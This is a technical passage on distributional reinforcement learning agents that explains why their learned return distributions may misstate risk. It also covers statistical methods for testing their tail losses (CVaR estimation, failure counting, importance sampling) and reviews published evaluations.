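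The argument for distributional agents is theoretical. Suppose every policy under consideration gives every action some probability. All of them then have the same worst and best possible returns, so features that predict those extremes remain useful when the policy changes. For quantiles near the extremes, the paper proves that the τ-quantiles of any two such policies differ by at most

2β × the smaller of τ and 1 − τ

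where β limits how fast the quantile can change with its level. At β = 100, the 0.5% quantiles of two policies differ by at most 1, while their medians can differ by up to 100.

This makes extreme quantiles convenient for learning features, but it also means they hardly distinguish one policy from another. When policies differ in their tails, the assumption about β often fails. Suppose one policy takes the toll-free shortcut 1% of the time and another takes it 99%. Both have the same worst possible return of −100, but their crash probabilities are 0.05% and 4.95%, so their 1% quantiles are −6 and −100.

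A related result shows that in a deterministic environment, with a small step size, the stored quantiles can match the agent's past training targets. Keeping these old targets may make the agent's features more general, but someone using the tail to estimate risk would mistake them for possible losses. For example, suppose an action always returns 0, but its distribution starts with all its probability at −40 because of an earlier mistake. With a step size of 0.01, about 13% of the probability is still at −40 after 200 correct updates. The estimated CVaR at 10% is then −40, even though the action has no risk.

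Dabney and colleagues added the predictions learned at different speeds to Rainbow, an agent that already learns distributions. This improved the mean score but not the median. They suggest that the two methods capture related information. They did not remove the distributional part from an agent to measure its contribution, and they note that only a full set of ablations could show which component causes which gain.

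*On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) analyses how extra predictions change a network's features during training. In a mathematical model with a very large number of predictions and fixed final-layer weights, the features come to reflect patterns in how states lead to one another, even though the network is trained only to predict returns.

Making more predictions does not always add information. If the agent never receives a reward, training an ensemble of ordinary value predictions drives the features towards 0. Predicting returns for randomly generated reward functions prevents this, and agents that did so generally performed well in Atari games with few rewards. In the same model, predicting the returns of several policies has the same effect as using their average, unless the weights for each policy start in separate directions.

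The main theory does not cover return distributions, and QR-DQN appears only as a comparison in the Atari experiments. But the case without rewards suggests a limit, because if an agent has seen only zero returns, the mean and all 200 quantiles have a target of 0, and the quantiles give the network nothing to learn beyond the mean.

Better features and an easier loss are hard to separate as explanations for the score gains. HL-Gauss produced the best features in the frozen-feature test, although its targets contain only the next state's mean. Cross-entropy can therefore improve features even when the agent predicts nothing about the return beyond its mean. The evidence for an easier loss is currently stronger because the experiments supporting it changed the loss directly.

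### More accurate means

A distributional agent can also score higher because it estimates the mean better. Rowland and colleagues explored this possibility with ER-DQN, their Atari agent that learns expectiles, including the mean. The tabular version of their method learns expected returns exactly, unlike the quantile method.

On 57 Atari games with three runs each, ER-DQN with 11 expectiles had a substantially higher mean score than QR-DQN with 200 quantiles. It also beat a naive version with 201 expectiles and no imputation step. Rowland and colleagues suggest that part of the improvement comes from exact means, but leave testing this to later work. ER-DQN and QR-DQN also learn different statistics with different losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mean's accuracy.

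Learning exact mean returns could explain why ER-DQN beats QR-DQN, but it cannot explain an advantage over DQN, because the ordinary Bellman equation also gives exact means when values are stored in a table. Any such advantage must come from how the agent learns from limited data or trains its network.

Theory does support an advantage with limited data. Farebrother and colleagues say their results are compatible with two 2023 papers that find statistical benefits in distributional learning, regardless of the loss function. One is on quantile temporal-difference learning for value estimation, and the other is by Kaiwen Wang and colleagues.

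The quantile method can make the estimated mean steadier because it limits the effect of extreme returns. With a step size of 0.05, an ordinary temporal-difference learner lowers its estimate by 50 after a return 1,000 below it, and by 500 after one 10,000 below it. A quantile learner moves each stored value by at most the step size, however large the loss. If extreme gains and losses are equally common, this limit reduces noise without shifting the estimated mean much. If only losses are extreme, the limit can leave the estimated mean too high, as in the 100-step chain.

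Wang and colleagues prove "small-loss" bounds on regret, the total expected reward an agent gives up while learning, compared with following the best policy throughout. These bounds are tighter when the best policy has small expected losses.

Knowing the distribution can also help when some returns vary much less than others. Suppose two roads have the same unknown mean return, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the agent drives each road n times. Squared error weights all trips equally, so the variance of the estimated mean is 25.25/n. If the standard deviations are known, giving the steadier road more weight can reduce the variance to about 0.99/n, so the same precision takes about one twenty-fifth as many trips.

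All of these benefits concern the expected return, not the tail.

### An experiment with four agents

The following experiment separates the effects of the loss, the distribution, and risk aversion. In a small driving game, the agent must learn to steer from images and then choose between the toll-free shortcut and the long way round. Steering makes the task hard enough for differences in training to matter, and the route choice has a known answer. Episodes have a fixed maximum length and returns are undiscounted.

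- **Squared error:** DQN with the Adam optimiser.
- **HL-Gauss:** the same network with a softmax output and the cross-entropy loss.
- **Mean-maximising C51:** the same output and loss, but with the next state's whole distribution in the training target.
- **Risk-averse C51:** the same as mean-maximising C51, except that it chooses actions by expected shortfall, using the target for the whole trip that gives the best CVaR at 10%.

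All four agents receive the accumulated reward as an input, so the risk-averse agent has no extra information. They use the same data budget, and the builder tunes the learning rate separately for each. In their Atari experiments, Farebrother and colleagues used a learning rate four times as high for C51 and Two-Hot as for squared error, so a shared rate could easily favour one loss over another.

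The builder must switch off reward clipping, which Atari agents commonly use to limit each reward to between −1 and 1. With clipping, the reward for a crash would be only −1, and even the risk-averse agent would take the shortcut. The grid must also extend well below −100.

If every agent steers perfectly and learns the correct values, the results should be:

| Agent | Route | Mean | CVaR at 10% |
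|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Shortcut | −5 | −50 |
| HL-Gauss | Shortcut | −5 | −50 |
| Mean-maximising C51 | Shortcut | −5 | −50 |
| Risk-averse C51 | Long way | −6 | −6 |

The three agents that maximise the mean should end up equal, so differences between them reflect how quickly and reliably they learn. Each comparison isolates a different change:

| Comparison | What changes | What a difference measures |
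|---|---|---|
| HL-Gauss against squared error | Output layer and loss | The effect of training by classification |
| Mean-maximising C51 against HL-Gauss | Distribution instead of mean in the target, and less artificial smoothing | The combined effect of the distribution and the smoothing |
| Risk-averse against mean-maximising C51 | The rule for choosing actions, in play and in the training targets | The effect of acting on the tail |

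Adding Two-Hot as a fifth agent would remove the ambiguity in the comparison between C51 and HL-Gauss. Two-Hot and C51 use the same loss and projection, and differ only in whether the target contains the next state's mean or its whole distribution.

An agent can have a better tail without being risk-averse. If HL-Gauss steers better than the squared-error agent, it will have fewer accidents and a better CVaR, even though it maximises only the mean. A poorly trained agent can also have a good tail by chance. The mean returns of the two routes differ by only 1, so an agent that underestimates the shortcut's mean by slightly more than that will take the long way.

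To help distinguish these cases, an evaluator can train each agent at several crash probabilities between 0.1% and 10% and record which route it takes. An agent that maximises the mean should take the shortcut whenever the crash probability is below 6%, while one that maximises CVaR at 10% should take it only below 0.6%. The routes therefore show which objective each agent's choices follow. This test also needs far fewer episodes than comparing average returns. The standard deviation on the shortcut is about 21.8, so it takes about 1,900 trips before a difference of 1 in the mean equals two standard errors.

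Even if the risk-averse agent switches near 0.6%, the experiment does not show that it needed to learn a return distribution. To test that, the builder can add an agent that uses the same target for the whole trip but learns only the expected shortfall, a single number per action. If this agent switches at the same point, the improvement comes from acting on the tail, not from learning the full distribution.

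## Testing whether an agent avoids large losses

A tester has to run new episodes and count the losses, because an agent's predicted return distribution is not evidence that the agent is safe. In the 100-step chain whose losses disappear in storage, the agent predicts a return of 0 with certainty, but about 18% of episodes lose 1,000 or more.

### Estimating the tail from fresh episodes

Before the first test episode, the tester fixes the risk measure, its level, the episode length, the discount factor and the worst acceptable value. For the driving agent, the requirement might be that a trip's undiscounted return has a CVaR at 10% no worse than −20. Choosing the measure after seeing the results makes the test easy to pass, because the tester can pick one that favours the agent. For example, the shortcut has a better 10% quantile than the long way round but a far worse CVaR at 10%.

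The tester then switches off learning and exploration, runs n episodes from the normal starting conditions and records the total return of each. The average of the lowest αn returns estimates CVaR at level α. For large n, its standard error is approximately

standard deviation of (q − Z)₊ / (α√n)

where q is the α-quantile and (q − Z)₊ is the shortfall below it. After 1,000 shortcut trips with 50 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for CVaR at 10% runs from about −64 to −36, so the agent clearly fails a limit of −20.

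Smaller levels need more episodes. For normally distributed returns with standard deviation σ, the numbers are:

| Statistic | Standard error | Episodes for a standard error of 0.1σ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | σ/√n | 100 |
| CVaR at 10% | 1.93σ/√n | 370 |
| CVaR at 5% | 2.47σ/√n | 610 |
| CVaR at 1% | 4.59σ/√n | 2,100 |

Returns with heavier tails require even more episodes. In 100 episodes, the worst 1% is a single episode, so the estimated CVaR at 1% is the worst return seen. Resampling the recorded episodes (the bootstrap) does not help, because it cannot add a crash that was never recorded.

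A tester who knows the worst possible return can calculate a lower bound on CVaR that holds for any distribution. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality implies, with 95% confidence, that the true share of returns below any threshold exceeds the observed share by at most √(3/(2n)), where n is the number of episodes. The tester adds that much probability at the worst possible return, removes the same amount from the best returns, and recomputes CVaR. For the 1,000 shortcut trips, this adds 3.9 percentage points to the crash rate and gives a lower bound of −89 on CVaR at 10%. For CVaR at 1%, the method needs about 15,000 episodes before the bound is better than the worst possible return.

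### Ruling out rare failures

Counting failures takes fewer episodes than estimating the whole tail, if the tester defines a failure beforehand, such as a return below −50. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% at n = 2,995, so about 3,000 episodes without a failure rule out a failure rate of 0.1% or more at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the number of episodes required is 3 divided by the failure rate to be ruled out.

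An agent has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it still has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 episodes. The tester can plan a longer test to allow for this, using about 4,700 episodes to allow one failure or 6,300 to allow two.

These figures are no longer valid if the builder uses the same test results to choose the best of several agents. If 20 versions of an agent each fail on 3% of trips and each drives 100 test trips, the chance that at least one has no failures is 62%. The builder should use one set of episodes to choose a version and a new set to test it.

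A low failure rate also doesn't indicate how large the failures are. If 0.1% of episodes each lose 1,000 and all others return 0, CVaR at 1% is −100.

### The baseline and the training seeds

As in the four-agent experiment, the baseline is a mean-maximising agent with the same architecture, data budget and tuning effort. Some agents take the risk measure as a setting, and their baseline is the same agent trained with the setting at the mean. One example is distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC), which handles continuous actions such as steering angles. A risk-aware controller for a four-legged robot can be tested the same way, with both versions walking on the same terrain. O-RAAC and CODAC learn offline, from recorded data, but testing them also requires new episodes, because other policies produced the recorded returns.

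Training the same agent twice with different random seeds can produce different policies. Running more episodes with one trained agent measures that agent more precisely, but it does not show how often the training method succeeds. If five separately trained agents all pass, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the training method's failure rate is no higher than about 45%. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 29 trained agents, all of which must pass. Someone who plans to deploy one particular agent should run most of the test episodes on that agent.

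### Checking the learned distribution

Some users also need the predictions themselves, for example to trigger an alarm when the predicted tail gets worse. A calibration check compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. If the learned 5% quantile at the start of an episode is correct, about 5% of new returns should fall below it. With 1,000 returns, the standard error of that share is 0.69 percentage points. If 8% fall below, the excess is more than four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance.

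The check should use one return per episode, because returns from successive steps share most of their rewards and so are not independent. The test episodes must also use the same policy and discounting as the prediction.

An agent can pass the quantile check at one level and still underestimate large losses. If the lowest return on C51's grid is −10, the agent represents the shortcut's crash as a 5% chance of −10. Its predicted 5% quantile is −10, and 5% of real returns fall below that, so it passes at that level. But its predicted CVaR at 5% is −10, while the true value is −100. Checking the 1% quantile would reveal the error, as would comparing the predicted CVaR with the observed one.

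Errors in different states can also cancel. If no returns fall below the learned 5% quantile in half of the states and 10% do in the other half, the overall share is still the correct 5%. The tester should therefore check dangerous states separately.

*Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) notes that quantile regression, the technique behind QR-DQN, does not guarantee reasonable coverage. A common fix is conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to adjust prediction intervals until they contain a chosen share of outcomes. Its usual guarantee assumes that the held-out data resemble future data, which may not be true while an agent is changing its policy. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) adapts the method to a policy's returns and tests it at a target coverage of 90%. An interval can reach this target even if all the returns outside it are large losses, so the tester should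 count the returns below the interval separately.

### Making rare events common in a simulator

Ordinary testing would take about three million episodes without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure happens less than once in a million episodes. Importance sampling reduces this number by making the hazard more common in a simulator. It then corrects for the change by weighting each episode by its probability under real conditions divided by its probability under test conditions.

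Suppose ice now affects only one trip in 1,000 and half of icy trips end in a crash, so the crash rate is 0.05%. The tester sets the simulator to produce ice on half of all trips. An icy trip gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a dry trip gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. Out of 1,000 simulated trips, about 250 crash, and the estimated crash rate is 250 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.05%. The standard error is about 5.5% of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 670,000 trips for the same precision.

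To estimate CVaR, the tester sorts the returns from worst to best, adds up their weights until the sum reaches αn, and takes the weighted average of those returns.

The method requires the tester to know the real probability of ice, because a tenfold error in that probability causes a tenfold error in the estimated crash rate. The simulator must also be able to produce every kind of failure that can really happen, because weighting can't account for failures that are missing from the simulator, such as brake failures.

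The weights must also stay within a reasonable range, which is difficult in long episodes because the ratios multiply from step to step. Suppose the tester raises the chance of a loss at each step from 0.2% to 2%. A loss-free episode has a weight of about 6 after 100 steps, but about 80 million after 1,000. Under the real conditions, 13.5% of 1,000-step episodes are loss-free, but the simulator would almost never produce one at the raised rate. The tester can detect this problem by checking the average weight, which should be about 1 but would almost certainly be far lower here. Running half of the episodes under the real conditions and using the combined probability in the weights keeps every weight at or below 2, but reduces the gain from the method.

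Some simulators can restart from any chosen state. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, use this to decide which states and actions to sample more often:

1. Sample every state and action a few times and build a rough model.
2. Calculate how strongly the randomness at each state and action affects the estimated CVaR.
3. Distribute most of the remaining samples in proportion to that influence, and spread a small share evenly.
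4. Estimate CVaR from the new samples by working backwards with a categorical grid.

In the gridworld CliffWalking, the method needed 32% to 45% as many samples as running complete episodes to reach the same accuracy. In an inventory problem, it needed 26% to 30% as many. But when every state and action mattered equally, its squared error was 4.3 to 5.4 times that of even sampling. The first step can also miss a rare hazard. If it takes twenty samples, it has a 98% chance of missing a one-in-1,000 outcome, and the method may then treat a dangerous state as harmless. Bourigault and colleagues reduce this risk by giving extra samples to frequently visited states, but this doesn't help if the dangerous state is rarely visited. The categorical grid also adds error.

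They also identify a case in which estimating the mean is enough. If the share of episodes that fall short of the best possible return is below α, then

CVaR_α = (mean − (1 − α) × best possible return) / α

The shortcut has a mean return of −5, and it returns 0 on 95% of trips and less than 0 on the rest. The worst 10% of trips therefore include all the losses, so the CVaR at 10% is −5/0.1 = −50. This calculation also multiplies any error in the mean by ten.

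Restarting a simulator can introduce errors. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, describes copying a game together with its random number generator, which gave every restarted episode the same future and made the game appear to have no randomness. Giving each copy a new random seed fixed this. Prasad also compared distributions estimated from 200 episodes each, and found that two samples from the same distribution differed in estimated risk by about 0.07 on average, and sometimes by more than 0.22. With a fixed threshold of 0.05, the test appeared to confirm two thirds of the agents' risk predictions, but all of these confirmations were due to noise. The remedy is to measure how much two samples of the same size differ when they come from the same action.

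### What published tests have measured

Many experiments on risk-averse agents do not measure the tail of the total return. Dabney and colleagues reported only average scores for risk-averse IQN on six Atari games. Moghimi and colleagues also used scores to compare two ways of handling hyperbolic discounting on 50 Atari games, with three seeds each. Their method did better in 39 games. In a separate investment problem, they used 10,000 episodes to estimate how often an agent reached its financial goals, which is closer to counting failures.

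*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes an IQN experiment with a large enough sample to measure the tail. The agent managed an inventory with occasional spikes in demand. The same trained network chose actions using quantile levels drawn either from the whole range or, in the risk-averse setting, only from 0 to 0.05. Over ten training seeds with 50,000 test episodes each, the risk-averse setting improved CVaR at 5% from −57.5 to −55.3.

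The risk-averse setting also had a higher mean return than the neutral setting, 36.4 against 34.9, although the gap is less than two standard errors. These returns are 90.1% and 86.4% of the mean return that exact planning achieves. An agent that truly maximised the mean would do at least as well on the mean as its risk-averse version, so the better tail may come from a generally better policy. The earlier example with L and G also contradicts the survey's claim that drawing only low quantile levels gives the best possible CVaR.

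Prasad tested whether the learned distributions correctly identify the choices in which risk matters. The audit measures the trade-off they imply between two actions as the average gap between the actions' quantiles minus the gap between their means. For the shortcut and the long way round, this is 10.4 − 1 = 9.4. The result is 0 if one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile, because risk-averse and mean-maximising agents can then choose the same action.

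The audit covered 33 QR-DQN, C51 and IQN agents on small versions of the games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. From each of 49 states per agent, Prasad restarted the game 2,000 times with each of the two actions that had the highest predicted means. The test refuted 40% to 95% of the largest 2% of claimed trade-offs, depending on the agent and game. After correction for multiple testing, it confirmed no trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. It refuted 79% of the largest claims for QR-DQN, compared with 81% when the claims were randomly reassigned to other states.

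The audit can detect real risk. Prasad also trained QR-DQN in a corridor where each step offers a choice between a certain reward and a gamble with the same mean. The agent could see the size of each gamble. The test confirmed 143 of 147 claims, and the agent's own CVaR identified the safer action in at least 99% of the states with a clear difference. QR-DQN can therefore learn risk well in a simple environment.

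Choosing actions by their learned CVaR had mixed results in the games. Among the states with the largest claims, Prasad examined those where the two actions clearly differed in true CVaR at 10%. In Breakout, choosing by QR-DQN's CVaR gave the safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% when choosing by its mean. In Seaquest, the figures were 34% and 63%. Since the audit confirmed no trade-offs, the safer action probably also had the better mean in most of these states. The Breakout result would then show that the CVaR output ranked the actions better, not that the agent correctly gave up some of the mean for safety.

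Several repairs did not solve the problem. Training QR-DQN to maximise CVaR at 25% left 88% to 98% of the largest claims false. Averaging five networks helped somewhat, with eight claims confirmed in Breakout but none in the other two games. Rescaling the predictions to fit the real outcomes reduced the false claims only by shrinking the predictions so much that they no longer identified any real trade-off. These results come from a single preprint on small games and concern the return from individual states rather than from the start of an episode. They are still strong evidence against using a learned tail without testing it.

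Muni and colleagues come closer to the recommended test, although their agent is not distributional. In a gridworld, they ran each risk-averse policy for 10,000 episodes, so even the worst 1% contains 100 episodes. They compared the CVaR of each policy's total discounted return with that of a risk-neutral policy, and the risk-averse policies had the better CVaR at small α. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) compares risk-sensitive planning methods, which search through simulated futures, by both CVaR and the number of catastrophic events. Using both is sensible because the count measures how often catastrophic events happen, while CVaR also reflects their size.

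In finance, a tester often has only one real price history. Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, trained a table-based agent to trade Bitcoin by optimising nested CVaR, without learning a return distribution. Their improved training procedure, which adjusts the step sizes and decides which actions to sample, reduced the average violation of the nested CVaR equation on the training data by about 85% across 20 seeds. This shows that training worked better, but not that the agent avoids large losses on new data.

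They then tested the agent on 918 later days. After transaction costs, it earned 23.6%, compared with 35.4% for buying and holding Bitcoin. Its largest fall from a peak was 6.5%, compared with 52.2% for Bitcoin. Its average loss over the worst 40% of days was 0.41% of capital, compared with 2.10% for buying and holding.

A simpler strategy that always kept 20% of its capital in Bitcoin had almost the same CVaR of daily losses, 0.42%. The two strategies also had nearly the same volatility, which suggests that the agent almost always took the smallest available position, 20% of capital, and mainly switched between betting on rising and falling prices. The agent earned more than the fixed strategy (23.6% against 11.3%), and its largest fall was smaller (6.5% against 12.6%). But all 20 trained agents faced the same prices, so the test covers only one market history and cannot measure the tail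 of the total return. Wu and colleagues also did not include a mean-maximising version of their agent.

| Study | Tail of the total return? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dabney and colleagues, IQN on Atari | No, average scores | Risk-averse settings helped in some games |
| Lim and Malik, stock options | Yes, but only ten real price histories per policy | Better CVaR than the usual rule |
| Moghimi and Ku, trading and Lunar Lander | Yes | Large variation between training runs |
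| *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, IQN for inventory | Yes | Slightly better CVaR, and a higher mean |
| Prasad, three distributional agents | No, the return from individual states | Most of the largest risk claims were false |
| Muni and colleagues, table-based agent | Yes, discounted | Better CVaR at small α |
| Moghimi and colleagues, investment and Atari | No, goal probabilities and scores | Nothing about large losses |
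| Wu and colleagues, Bitcoin trading | No, daily losses on one price history | Lower losses than buying and holding, similar to a fixed 20% position |

### Signs of trouble

Some test results point to particular faults:

| Sign | What it suggests | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted tail ignores a known hazard | The grid or reward clipping cuts off the loss, the projection drops it, or the data do not contain it | Start episodes in the hazard and compare predictions with outcomes |
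| Changing the risk setting does not change behaviour | The environment offers no trade-off, or the agent has not learned one | Add a choice whose correct answer is known |
| The mean improves but the tail does not | The agent has become better at ordinary episodes | Compare agents that differ in only one component |
| The tail improves together with the mean | The agent has become more skilled overall | Train the mean-maximising agent for longer |
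| The predicted distribution is wide where the outcome is certain | The spread comes from training errors | Restart from that state many times |
| The gain disappears when conditions change | The agent relied on the hazard rates in its training data | Repeat the test at several hazard rates |

When an agent ignores a hazard, finding where its prediction goes wrong helps the tester identify the cause. If the agent predicts the −100 correctly on the icy road but not at the start of the trip, the updates failed to carry the loss back to the start. If it predicts no crash even on the icy road, the tester should first check the grid, the reward clipping and the number of crashes in the data.

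A wide distribution sometimes only means that training is unfinished. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an environment that always gives the same outcome, where the learned distribution starts out wide and narrows as the estimates improve. More training does not always help. In Breakout, Prasad found states in which the player had already lost the ball and all 2,000 restarted episodes gave the same return, yet the agent still predicted that its actions carried different risks. Across all 15 QR-DQN runs on the three games, the largest predicted trade-offs grew during training.

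Changed conditions can make a correct decision dangerous. Suppose the driving agent learned its route when ice affected 1% of trips. The shortcut then had a crash rate of 0.5% and a CVaR at 10% of −5, better than the long way's −6, so the agent was right to prefer it. If ice now affects 10% of trips and the agent still takes the shortcut, its CVaR is −50. Even a million test trips under the old conditions would not have revealed this. Repeating the test at several rates of ice shows when the agent's CVaR becomes unacceptable. If the limit is −20, the agent fails once ice affects more than 4% of trips.
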